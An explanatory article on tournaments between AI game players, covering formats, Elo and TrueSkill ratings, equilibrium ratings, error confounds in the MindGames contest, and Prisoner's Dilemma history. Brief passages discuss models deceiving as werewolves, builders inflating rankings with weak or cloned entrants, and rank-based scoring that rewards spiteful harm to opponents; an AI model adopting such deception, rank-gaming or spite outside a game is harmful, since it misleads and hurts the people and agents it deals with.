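# Tournaments between independently built AI game players: what they show about cooperation, competition and adaptation

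## What is a tournament between AI players, and why study agents this way?

A tournament between AI players is a competition in which programs built by different people play a game against one another under common rules, with no human choosing the moves. Each builder prepares a player (or entrant) independently, usually without knowing what the others are building. Organisers then arrange the games, record the results and rank the players. Such tournaments have used chess, poker, Pokémon battles, the video game StarCraft and the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes a typical student event, in which teams from Boston-area universities built poker programs for one of three regional heats, and the best five from each heat earned a place in a final with a $100,000 prize.

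The players are built in different ways. A *bot* runs mostly on ordinary code written by people. Other players are neural networks that learned the game from huge numbers of recorded or simulated matches. A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to make its decisions. Its builder adds a *scaffold* of prompts, tools, memory and code that checks the model's output.

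With language models, it matters who supplied the scaffold. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google launched with its data-science site Kaggle, gives every model the same kind of connecting code, so the contest is between models from different companies. In the MindGames Challenge, a 2025 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams designed and entered whole agents, so a high place could reflect a good model, a good scaffold or both.

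### Formats

In a *round robin*, every player meets every other player equally often, so no player gets an easier set of opponents. The number of pairs, n(n−1)/2 for n players, grows quickly, from 45 with 10 players to 741 with 39. Each pair also has to play many times, because luck decides many single games.

A *knockout* needs far fewer games, because players drop out after one loss, or after two in the double-elimination version. However, two strong players can meet early. The StarCraft contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, began in 2010 with a double-elimination knockout of about 60 games, and one person started them by hand on two laptops. Churchill recalls in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that entrants complained that the result depended on lucky pairings. For 2011, he and a student wrote software that ran a round robin of 2,340 games instead, with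 30 games for each pair of bots.

A *ladder* has no fixed end. Players stay in the pool, and the system matches them repeatedly and updates their ratings after each game. Ratings are numbers estimated from past results and used to predict who will beat whom. Builders can usually replace a player with a better version at any time. In a Pokémon card-game contest on Kaggle in 2026, each team could submit five agents a day for continuous automated matches, according to Insider Gaming.

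Organisers often combine these formats. Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout between eight models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explained that the knockout was mainly for spectators and that the official ranking came from a round robin with more than a hundred matches per pair. By November 2026 the platform covered 39 models and ten games, and a plain round robin had become too expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that keeps assigning games to closely matched pairs and assigns fewer to pairs whose order is already clear. It ran 147,015 games, compared with the 384,200 that full quotas for the same pairs would have required. Running the models still cost about $1.4 million.

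### Kinds of game

In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum. So is Colonel Blotto, one of the games in MindGames, in which two players with equal numbers of troops secretly divide them among several battlefields and the larger force takes each field.

In a *mixed-motive* game, players can gain by cooperating but also have a reason to compete or betray each other. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet two defectors get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The joint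 total varies between 2 and 6, so one player can gain without the other losing. Repeating the game changes the problem, because a player can then reward or punish what the other did last time.

Team games combine cooperation and competition in one match. In Codenames, two teams of two compete to identify words on a board. One partner gives a single-word clue and the other guesses which words it points to. Partners share all their interests with each other and none with the opposing team.

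A tournament's scoring can make a game more competitive. Game Arena includes a bargaining game in which both sides profit from a deal and both get nothing if talks fail. But for the overall leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues convert every match to a win, a draw or a loss, so two negotiators can't both win.

### Frozen players and players with memory

A *frozen* player does not change from one game to the next. Game Arena uses frozen players, models whose internal weights stay fixed. The final stage of MindGames did too. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the contest's organisers and participants, reports that teams first improved their agents on an open ladder, and then the organisers froze the submissions and reset all ratings. Freezing makes a ranking easier to interpret because the players don't change while they are being measured. A frozen player can still adapt within a match. If it plays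 ten rounds against the same opponent, for example, it can read the earlier rounds before choosing its next move.

Other tournaments let players carry memory from game to game. The AIIDE contest has allowed StarCraft bots to save files about their opponents since 2012. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes a case in which this kind of memory affected a result. In the knockout stage of the 2017/18 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, which also admits non-students, a bot from Facebook's AI lab, CherryPi, lost 0–3 to a bot named KillerBot. CherryPi then advanced through the losers' half of the bracket, met KillerBot again in the final and won 4–2 by exploiting its experience of their previous games. These results don't show whether CherryPi was the stronger bot all along, because in the final it had information that it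 lacked in the first match.

On a ladder, builders watch their player lose, find the weakness and upload a fix, so the player may improve over several weeks even if the program itself learns nothing.

### How a tournament differs from a fixed test and from self-play

Most measurement of AI systems relies on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers. Plomecka and colleagues give the familiar complaints that models reach the top of the scale, the questions leak into training data, and the test stops separating good systems from better ones. In a tournament, the difficulty comes from the opponents and rises as they improve. Unlike a fixed test, the other players also react. They can bluff, retaliate, misunderstand a hint or change their plans after seeing yours.

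However, a tournament result shows only how a player ranks against the particular players that entered. This is one of several problems with ratings.

*Self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself, is among the most successful ways to train a game player. Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, learned the hidden-piece board game Stratego from 163 million games against itself and then beat a four-time world champion 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Self-play can work in two-player zero-sum games because any such game, if finite, has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, and self-play can come close to that strategy.

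That guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Two copies that train together may settle on a private convention, such as a certain odd clue always meaning "guess the top row", and score very well with it, but a stranger won't know it. *Cross-play*, which matches players that were built or trained separately, exposes this problem, and a tournament is cross-play on a large scale. In Game Arena's team games, however, each team consists of copies of a single model, so only the opponents are unfamiliar. Good results there are little evidence that a model can cooperate with an unfamiliar teammate.

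Because the builders don't coordinate, each player is part of the environment the others have to cope with. The *best response*, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a given set of opponents, therefore depends on which players enter. Overmind, a bot from the University of California, Berkeley, won the main AIIDE event in 2010. It hadn't become any weaker by 2011, but it did not return. Churchill reports that its makers said early attacks beat it easily (they also didn't want to publish their code, as the new rules required).

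Separately built players usually start from existing code, though. The AIIDE contest publishes its entrants' code so that newcomers can borrow from it, and by 2017 more than ten active bots were based on a single one, UAlbertaBot.

### Why this might tell us something about deployed agents

The case for studying agents through tournaments is that the games resemble situations agents will face outside the laboratory. Agents from different developers will meet, for example when one negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. They will adapt to one another and sometimes have to share a task. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) start from this expectation in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, and add that existing tests of such abilities are narrow and often lack interaction. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, makes a similar case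 for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which villagers try to identify the liars among them through conversation. Kelly argues that agents will need to negotiate and handle ambiguity at work, and that a game lets researchers study a model's capacity to deceive without real victims.

This seems a good reason to run tournaments. It is a much weaker reason to trust that behaviour in them will carry over, partly because Kelly manages the product in question. Games also have agreed rules, a definite end and a known score, while a commercial negotiation may lack all of these. Tournaments most resemble negotiations in their social situation, because nobody coordinated the builders and each agent has to act on guesses about the others.

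Three questions suit this setting particularly well:

- When many people build players for the same game without consulting one another, do they arrive at different strategies or converge on one? If deployed agents converge, they may also share weaknesses.
- Do players learn across games, so that they do better against an opponent they have met before? The answer requires opponents that persist from game to game, and some way to separate the player's learning from its builder's.
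- Can players work in a team with partners they have never trained with or agreed a plan with? Researchers call this *ad hoc teamwork*. Speed is part of the difficulty, since a teammate that needs ten seconds to think may be answering a situation that no longer exists.

### A short history

- 1970: The North American Computer Chess Championship, one of the first tournaments for chess programs, began in New York. A world championship followed in Stockholm in 1974, and the Soviet program Kaissa won it.
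- 1980: The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of round robins for programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which a very short cooperative program, Tit for Tat, won.
- 2010: The AIIDE StarCraft contest started. AIIDE called for entries to the 2026 contest as the eighteenth, by the organisers' own count.
- August 2025: Kaggle Game Arena opened with chess between language models, and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026.
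- July to December 2025: NeurIPS hosted MindGames, which drew 944 agents from 76 teams, and the PokéAgent Challenge, with over 100 teams and over 100,000 battles. Neither is on the list of sixteen contests that NeurIPS (2026) announced for the following year, but PokéAgent continues as a permanent leaderboard.

### From submission to ranking

The PokéAgent Challenge is a convenient example of a full cycle because Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) document each stage in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. The contest had 100 teams across two tracks. In the Speedrunning Track, an agent played through the opening of a Pokémon adventure game alone, against the clock. Only the Battling Track set players against each other. Its battles are two-player and zero-sum, and each side begins without knowing important details of the other's team of creatures.

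A team first built its player. Many started from the organisers' published models and training data, which included 4 million battles reconstructed from human play and 18 million simulated ones. The team then connected the player to a special server, separate from the one where people play. (AIIDE does this differently: builders hand over the program, and the organisers run it on their own machines.)

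Next the server paired the player with an opponent, either another entrant or one of the organisers' own players. These house players kept matches running on the ladder when few entrants were online and gave all entrants some opponents in common. The organisers kept several strong house players private so that no team could practise against them offline.

Each turn, the server showed each player what it was allowed to see. Each player then chose one of about nine possible actions, and the server worked out their combined effect, which was partly random. A battle lasted roughly 20 to 100 turns. Battles were timed, and some language-model agents lost because they ran out of time. At the end, the server stored the result and updated both players' ratings.

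This loop ran through a practice period from July to October 2025, when teams played about 75,000 battles and could restart under a new name as often as they wished. In late October the organisers reset the leaderboards and limited each team to one name. Over the next two weeks the entrants played another 35,000 battles under two rulesets, one from the earliest Pokémon games and one from the latest. In each ruleset, the top two teams by Elo, a rating updated after every game, qualified for the final. Six more qualified on a rating fitted to their whole record, for which they needed at least 250 battles. Teams that had extended the organisers' public models took thirteen of the sixteen places across the two rulesets.

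The finals were knockout matches seeded by the qualifying results, and the first player to win 50 battles advanced. PA-Agent, a trained neural network, beat 4thLesson 50–28 under the older rules. Foul Play, a program that searches ahead through possible moves, beat a player named Q 50–14 under the newer ones. Both winners had led the qualifying stage.

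## What does a tournament ranking measure?

A ranking turns thousands of results into a single order. That order depends partly on skill, but also on which formula converts results into ratings, who else entered, what happens when a player makes an illegal move, and how the game awards points. Changing any of those other factors could produce a different winner, even if no player's skill changed.

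### Elo and TrueSkill

The best-known rating is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player has a number R, and the gap between two numbers gives the score that one player should expect against the other, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1,700 and B is rated 1,500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games, A should score about 76 points. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating of 1,700 is meaningful only within the pool that produced it.

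After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. If K is 32 and A's expected score against B is about 0.75, A gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss. An upset therefore changes the ratings much more than an expected result.

Updating after every game suits a ladder, where players come and go. But it gives the latest games extra influence, which makes little sense if the players don't change. In that case, organisers can use the same curve to fit all the ratings at once to the complete record. Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model. Game Arena's overall leaderboard uses one, and Plomecka and colleagues balance it across the ten games so that a quick game with many matches doesn't dominate the total.

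Elo rates players in one-against-one games. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online video games, also handles teams and games with several sides. It gives each player a mean μ, the current estimate of skill, and an uncertainty σ. In MindGames, every agent started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. After a match, μ goes up or down, by more if the result was surprising, and σ usually shrinks as the agent plays more games.

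The uncertainty affects predictions too. For two players, TrueSkill puts A's chance of winning at

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and β stands for the luck in a single game (usually 25/6). Take a five-point gap in the means. If both players have long records and σ = 1, the stronger one should win about 80% of the time. If both are new and σ = 8.3, the same gap gives only 65%, because the gap itself may be an accident.

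TrueSkill calculates a team's skill by adding up its members' skills. After a game of Codenames, it receives only the result, so it raises the mean skill estimates of both winning partners, with a larger increase for the partner whose rating is less certain. One game can't show which partner deserved the credit. TrueSkill can distinguish their skills only if they also play with other partners.

The uncertainty matters in practice. In the Codenames results for large models in MindGames, an agent that had played and won a single game had the highest mean, 31.4, with a σ of 6.7. An agent from the team RLGaming ranked seventh with a mean of 30.4 and a σ of 1.4 after 75 games. The organisers only counted agents with at least 30 games, which disqualified the apparent leader.

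### Why the ranking depends on who enters

Elo and TrueSkill each place players on a single scale of strength. But game-playing programs can form cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A single scale can't represent such a cycle, which researchers call *non-transitive*.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. In a round robin, every player wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, so all three average 50%. Now two more people enter exact copies of C. B wins 90% of its games against all three Cs, so its average rises to 70%. A wins only 10% against them and falls to 30%. Each C stays at 50%, since it wins half its games against its copies. B now clearly wins the tournament, although none of the original players has changed.

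Elo ratings fitted to these results put B about 120 points above the Cs and A about 120 points below them. With a gap of 241 points, the Elo formula predicts that B will beat A in 80% of their games, but A beats B in 90% of them.

Exact copies are rare in tournaments, but near-copies are common, such as the StarCraft bots based on UAlbertaBot and the PokéAgent finalists that extended the organisers' models. In MindGames, the team In2AI entered many variants of one model, some of which apparently differed only in a setting that controls how random the output is. In2AI had seven of the ten highest-rated large-division entries at Colonel Blotto. If near-copies share a weakness, a player that happens to exploit it will benefit in many games and rank well above an otherwise equally good player that doesn't.

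Someone could also skew a ranking on purpose. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit questions and vote on which of two language models answered better. Anyone can submit any number of questions, so a supporter could raise a model's ranking by repeatedly asking the kind of question it handles best. In a tournament that allows several entries per builder, a builder could do the same by adding players that its main entry easily beats.

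Rankings also have a slower effect on what people build. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep releasing whichever model would get the highest rating. Each simulated model had several independent skills, and each test question drew on those skills in different proportions. Under Elo, the developers improved whichever skill the questions over-represented, and the models became steadily more specialised. Under the rating that Liu and colleagues propose, the models kept a broader mix of skills. The simulation is simple, and the researchers were using it to support their own method. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because an average gives more weight to whatever is common, and in a tournament that depends on the other entrants.

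### Game-theoretic ratings

One remedy is to weight opponents unequally. The weights can come from an imagined game in which two managers each pick an entrant to play for them, and each wants to win. Sending the same entrant every time may be a mistake, because the other manager can send whatever beats it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices, possibly random, where neither manager can gain by changing only their own. An entrant's rating is then its average result against the equilibrium mix of opponents.

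In the cycle above, the equilibrium is to send A, B and C a third of the time each. After the two copies of C are added, the managers still send some version of C a third of the time in total. B scores 10% against A, 50% against itself and 90% against C, so it averages 50% against this mix. A and C also average 50%. The players remain tied, which seems right because nothing about their abilities justified breaking the tie.

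Marris and colleagues call this property *clone invariance*: adding a copy of an entrant leaves every existing rating unchanged, and the copy gets the same rating as the original. Plain averages and Elo lack this property. Nash averaging, the method just described, has it only in two-player zero-sum games.

Other games pose a difficulty because they can have many equilibria. Liu and colleagues give the example of driving, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right. If two equilibria imply different ratings, somebody has to choose between them. Finding an equilibrium can also take an impractical amount of computing.

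Marris and colleagues avoid this problem with a looser idea, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A single lottery picks all the players' choices together, and no player could do better on average by ignoring it and committing to one fixed choice. Among these equilibria, they look for the one where players would lose most by ignoring the lottery. An entrant's *deviation rating* is what a player would gain by always choosing that entrant instead. No player can gain this way at an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero, and weaker entrants have negative ratings.

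Google DeepMind's *polarix*, a software library for equilibrium ratings, includes a worked example in which five agents are scored on three tasks. A strong all-rounder scores 5, 4 and 5, and each of three specialists is the best at one task. One specialist scores 3, 5 and 2, and a weak all-rounder scores 3, 4 and 3, so these two tie on a plain average. The library treats the evaluation as a game in which two players choose agents and a third chooses the task that best separates them. The strong all-rounder gets the top rating of zero. But the equilibrium also gives all three specialists a substantial share because each can beat the strong all-rounder on its own task, which a plain average doesn't show.

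These ratings make assumptions of their own:

- *The designers have chosen a game.* In polarix, the task player tries to separate the agents. Another designer might want it to pick the hardest tasks, and would get other ratings.
- *Strong opposition is what matters.* A player that loses to everything gets little or no weight at the equilibrium, so results against it hardly count. That's reasonable when looking for the best player. It is less so for predicting how an agent will do among strangers of mixed quality.
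- *The table of results is accurate.* An equilibrium can shift a lot when a few close matchups change, so a rating needs enough games for every important pair. Clone invariance also covers exact copies, and two variants of one model are only approximately copies.

Game Arena uses a rating of this kind for Werewolf, which suits Elo badly because it has many players, two unequal sides and hidden roles. *Game Arena* (2026), a paper on the platform, reports "Game Theoretic Evaluation" ratings from 31,472 games, with confidence intervals from recalculating the ratings on 1,000 random resamples. The method splits each model's rating into the parts it earned in each role, so it can show that a model lies well as a werewolf but reasons poorly as a villager, which a single average would hide. Zero is the break-even point on this scale but the best possible score in polarix, so numbers from different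 equilibrium ratings shouldn't be compared directly.

The published Werewolf leaderboard, dated 22 January 2026, listed an "Equilibrium Rating" for each model. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places and also had the highest Elo ratings in chess. *Game Arena* adds that Flash cost only a little more per game than the cheapest good option, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, and played much better. Google made the two leading models, runs the platform and chose the rating method, so it is helpful that the paper also compares its ratings with Elo and with OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill.

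If a game is small enough for a computer to solve exactly, researchers can test a player against the solution, and the result doesn't depend on who else enters the tournament. *GENSTRAT* (2026) did this for 27 of its 50 games, with ten language models playing both seats of the same deals. The leading models broke even against the solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move 99% of the time, and almost as often in the hardest third of the games, where most other leading models dropped to between 87% and 95%.

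A player that breaks even against the equilibrium can still be beaten. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks rock, paper and scissors at random, but loses every game to one who notices and plays paper. *GENSTRAT* found that none of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, randomised as the equilibrium does. This weakness shows only against an opponent that looks for it. The researchers also still have to let models play each other in the unsolved games, which include the ones that separate the models best.

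### What MindGames measured

A rating formula uses only the results it is given, and those results can mean something different from what the organisers intended. The MindGames contest is the best-documented case of this, largely because *MINDGAMES* audits its own leaderboards in detail.

The 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games, 4,264 of them in the final stage. There were four games in two tracks. The Generalization Track combined three of them:

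- Colonel Blotto, with 20 troops to divide among three fields in each of nine rounds.
- A Prisoner's Dilemma for three players, who could chat before each decision and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent.
- Codenames, on a board of 25 words. One of them is an "assassin" that loses the game for any team that guesses it.

The Social Deduction Track consisted only of Secret Mafia, a game related to Werewolf. Two of the six players are mafia members who know each other's roles and eliminate one player every night. A doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers try to identify them and vote them out during the day. Each track had an Efficient division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division without those restrictions.

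In2AI, a team from Innopolis University, had the best result. It used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 8 billion parameters, and this single model won both divisions of the Generalization Track, ahead of teams that had written prompts for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The training included a lot of practice in producing legal moves, which was a large part of the contest.

The four games treated invalid moves very differently:

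| Game | What followed an invalid move | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The software replaced it with "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then loss of the game | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue lost the game at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then elimination; the software corrected the doctor's and detective's errors | 50.3% |

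The software repaired every mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the zero for that game isn't evidence of perfect play. The repairs may also have distorted the results a little. The software counted a garbled answer as cooperation, so an opponent that defected in that round collected the full 5 points.

Errors are most serious in the Secret Mafia results. RLGaming's entrant won the small-model division with a TrueSkill mean of 27.2, but an opponent made an error in 129 of its 130 games. The entrant itself made an error in 4 games, and only one game was free of errors. The runner-up made errors in 10 of its 132 games, and its opponents made errors in 131.

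Errors occurred in 50.3% of Secret Mafia games across both divisions but in nearly all of the winner's games, because the small-model field was tiny and included one unreliable player. Its seven ranked entrants filled 798 seats, enough for about 133 six-player games, so nearly the same group met every time. One of them, from a team called Order of the Phoenix, played in 132 games and made an error in 111. Those errors spoiled most of the division's results, so the other entrants did well largely by staying in the game while someone else broke the rules.

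The authors call this an *error-survival confound* and propose two warning signs that organisers of other contests can check:

- More than about 30% of games contain an error.
- The median game that ends early does so before half its expected length.

When both signs are present, the authors advise interpreting a high rank as robustness to other players' failures rather than strategic skill. Secret Mafia clearly shows both signs. Its failed games lasted under three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so many ended before anyone had much to deduce. Codenames passes the 30% mark, but its failed games got through a larger share of their normal length, and the authors treat its ranking as a mixture of strategy and rule-following. The thresholds come from four games in one contest and are best treated as a rule of thumb.

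They can also miss a problem further down the table. Colonel Blotto, with errors in 8.5% of its games, counts as one of the contest's clean games, and the results for the top three places were clean. But fourth-placed Corleone won 73 of its 183 games, 71 of them because its opponent forfeited. Those forfeits must all have come from fifth-placed Odyssean, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games, since no other ranked entrant forfeited any. Against opponents who made legal moves, Corleone won about two games in 112. TrueSkill reduced the effect on the ratings because beating a very weak opponent earns little, and Corleone finished far behind third place (17.4 against 29.8). A ranking by wins alone would have been more misleading.

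In other cases, TrueSkill and win rate disagree for less obvious reasons. In the Unlimited division of Secret Mafia, one agent won 77% of its games and ended with a TrueSkill mean of −0.1, while another won 66% and reached 4.7. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because TrueSkill also accounts for the strength of opponents. But with so many forfeits in this game, it is hard to know how much a win over a strong opponent reflects skill.

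Rankings can also depend on which roles agents are assigned. In Secret Mafia, nearly every agent won more often as a mafia member than in the other roles, so an agent assigned that role more often had an advantage. No role had a consistent edge in Codenames. Reporting results separately by role accounts for this. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gave seven language models separate Elo ratings for their games as werewolves and as villagers in a Werewolf round robin.

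Builders can also inflate a rating by choosing when to play. During the open stage of MindGames, some entrants raised their ratings by repeatedly beating the organisers' weak house players. For the final, the organisers mostly matched entrants with each other, fixed the house players' ratings and required more games. This left a small pool of players, and the organisers suggest that a track needs more than 15 active agents for stable ratings.

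Some of these problems have statistical remedies. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separately models how likely a game is to end early, because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and who wins if it doesn't. Fitted to about 38,000 two-player matches in 30 games, the model gives each player one score for reliability and another for proficiency. Two scores describe a player better than a single rating does, but a user who wants a working agent will care about both, because a skilled negotiator that often forfeits isn't much use.

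The MindGames organisers instead froze a set of strong, reliable entrants from 2025, and anyone can now run a new agent through 198 games against them. The reference players' ratings never change, so scores from different months are comparable. However, the field is narrow (three opponents in the Generalization Track) and there are rather few games. With 30 games of Blotto, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 18 percentage points either way.

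### How scoring rules change what is rewarded

Even with flawless players and plenty of games, organisers have to decide what counts as winning. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, for example, named winners in two ways. Under *total bankroll*, the program with the highest combined winnings against all the others won. Under *instant run-off*, the organisers removed the program with the lowest total, recalculated the winnings among the rest, and repeated this until one program was left.

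Total bankroll favours programs that find and exploit weak players, while the run-off favours programs that are hard to beat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful program wins 10 chips per hundred hands from an aggressive one and 50 from a weak one, and the aggressive program wins 200 from the weak one. The aggressive program wins on total bankroll, with 190 chips to the careful program's 60. In a run-off, the weak program is eliminated first, the 200 chips it lost to the aggressive program no longer count, and the careful program wins the remaining match. Builders understood this difference, and in 2011 the University of Alberta's group entered different versions of its program Hyperborean in the two contests.

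Neither rule made two-player poker more competitive, because the game is already zero-sum. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that a ranking can change the incentives more deeply in a mixed-motive game.

He thinks the ideal is to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, so that 100 points bring $100 whatever the others get. Organisers rarely do this. It would pay people merely for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might fall under gambling law. Most tournaments reward the top places with money or attention. That already favours risky strategies, because an entrant who cares only about winning will prefer a 10% chance of first place to a certain fifteenth place.

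Oesterheld's main concern is that ranking players encourages spite. For example, a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might occasionally get the chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any itself. A player trying to maximize its points has no reason to do this, but one trying to maximize its rank always does, because the opponent may drop below it in the table. It would even give up a few of its own points to hurt its opponent. A tournament meant to find good cooperators would then select for players that hurt others whenever they can avoid punishment.

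How much this matters depends on the game and the number of entrants. With two entrants, a ranking makes any game zero-sum. With a hundred, harming a random opponent seldom changes your place. Harming a rival can matter more if only a couple of players have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to harm an opponent without losing much yourself. Games with more kinds of moves may offer more, such as the 2026 edition of the programming contest Battlecode, which includes an option to betray.

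His solution is to split the entrants at random into two pools. Players in pool A meet only players in pool B, and each pool has its own ranking. Since you are never ranked against anyone you play, lowering an opponent's score can't improve your place.

Splitting the entrants into two pools has drawbacks, which Oesterheld acknowledges. Each player meets about half as many opponents, so the estimate of its quality is less reliable. With 40 entrants, an even split gives each player 20 opponents, compared with 39 in a round robin. The tournament also produces two winners, and outsiders will want to know which is better. They can compare the two scores, or download the players and run a full round robin. If people expect that unofficial ranking to carry prestige, the reason for spite returns. Organisers could publish only the order within each pool, but then nobody could tell a narrow second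 place from a distant one, and the reward for gambling on first place, which the split doesn't remove anyway, would grow.

It also can't help if the game's own score compares the players. MindGames had this problem in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The players earned the usual points from each opponent over five rounds. At the end, the game replaced these points with +1 for the player or players with the highest total and −1 for everyone else.

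If all three players cooperate throughout, each gets 3 points from each of two opponents for five rounds, which makes 30. If all three always defect, each gets 10. Cooperation therefore earns three times as many points, but under the contest's rule everybody ties for first and gets +1 in both cases. The rule penalizes players who cooperate while another defects. If one player defects against both others in the last round only, it finishes with 34 points and they have 27, so they drop from +1 to −1.

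Two players can still beat a constant defector under this rule if they cooperate with each other and defect against it. Each partner then earns 3 + 1 = 4 points a round, while the defector earns 2. The scoring therefore still rewards some cooperation, when it is directed against a third player.

One team, RLGaming, trained a small model on recorded games and reported that its agents tended towards an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma where everyone defects. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to narrow training data. The recordings included games played by simple programs written to defect, and the same agents had also learned Blotto allocations that worked only against particular opponents. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since it removed most of the benefit of mutual cooperation, but the paper doesn't test this.

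Even if the rule encouraged constant defection, that strategy rarely won. RLGaming's small-model entrant won 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage, compared with 97.9% for In2AI's. Measuring how much the scoring contributed would require training the same model on games scored by points and on games scored by placing, with the same variety of opponents in both.

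## What have Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments shown about cooperation?

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player, but only if another round is likely enough. How likely depends on the payoffs, shown here with your score first in each cell:

| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

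### When cooperation can last

If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected number of further rounds is w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w). When w is 0.9, that is nine rounds.

Now suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect once, and then defects for the rest of the match. Game theorists call this strategy Grim Trigger. By defecting, you gain 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). From then on the best you can get is 1 point a round instead of 3, so you lose 2 in every later round. Defection doesn't pay if

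2 × w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which means w ≥ 1/2.

Tit for Tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies your previous move. You can therefore defect once, collect 5, and go back to cooperating. Tit for Tat defects once in return, which gives you 0 in the next round instead of 3, and then both of you cooperate again. You gain 2 points now and lose 3 in the next round, if there is one. Defection doesn't pay if

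3w ≥ 2, which means w ≥ 2/3.

Defecting forever against Tit for Tat has the same result as defecting against Grim Trigger, so the stricter limit of 2/3 applies. When the chance of another round is between 1/2 and 2/3, permanent retaliation can make a selfish opponent cooperate, but Tit for Tat can't. A strategy that forgives quickly needs a longer expected future to sustain cooperation.

Above these thresholds cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any value of w, because a player who starts cooperating alone just loses points. If players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes their reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. For this reason, organisers often hide the length of a match or set it at random.

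### Axelrod's two tournaments

Robert Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries and matches of a fixed length. Each program played every other entrant, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with the highest average score.

Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, including from readers of computer hobbyist magazines. The second tournament had 63 players, and the match lengths were hidden from them. Axelrod had drawn five lengths in advance, assuming a 0.346% chance of ending after each move, which makes w about 0.997, far above both thresholds. Rapoport re-entered Tit for Tat, which won again.

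Axelrod attributed its success to five properties:

- It was *nice*, meaning that it never defected first.
- It was *provocable*, so it answered a defection.
- It was *forgiving*, and returned to cooperation when the opponent did.
- It was *not envious*. Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by earning a good score with almost everyone.
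- It was *simple*, so other players could easily work out what it was doing.

These lessons became famous, but they came from one particular set of competing programs. Entrants in the second tournament knew how well Tit for Tat had done in the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

### What happened when researchers reran the second tournament

The software Axelrod used to run his tournaments is lost, but the code entrants submitted to the second one survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the original Fortran programs with almost no changes. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once.

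Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen (file name k42r) won 31%, so a different set of random numbers could easily have given Axelrod another winner. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation. It also checks every 25 moves whether the opponent seems random or hostile, and starts defecting if so.

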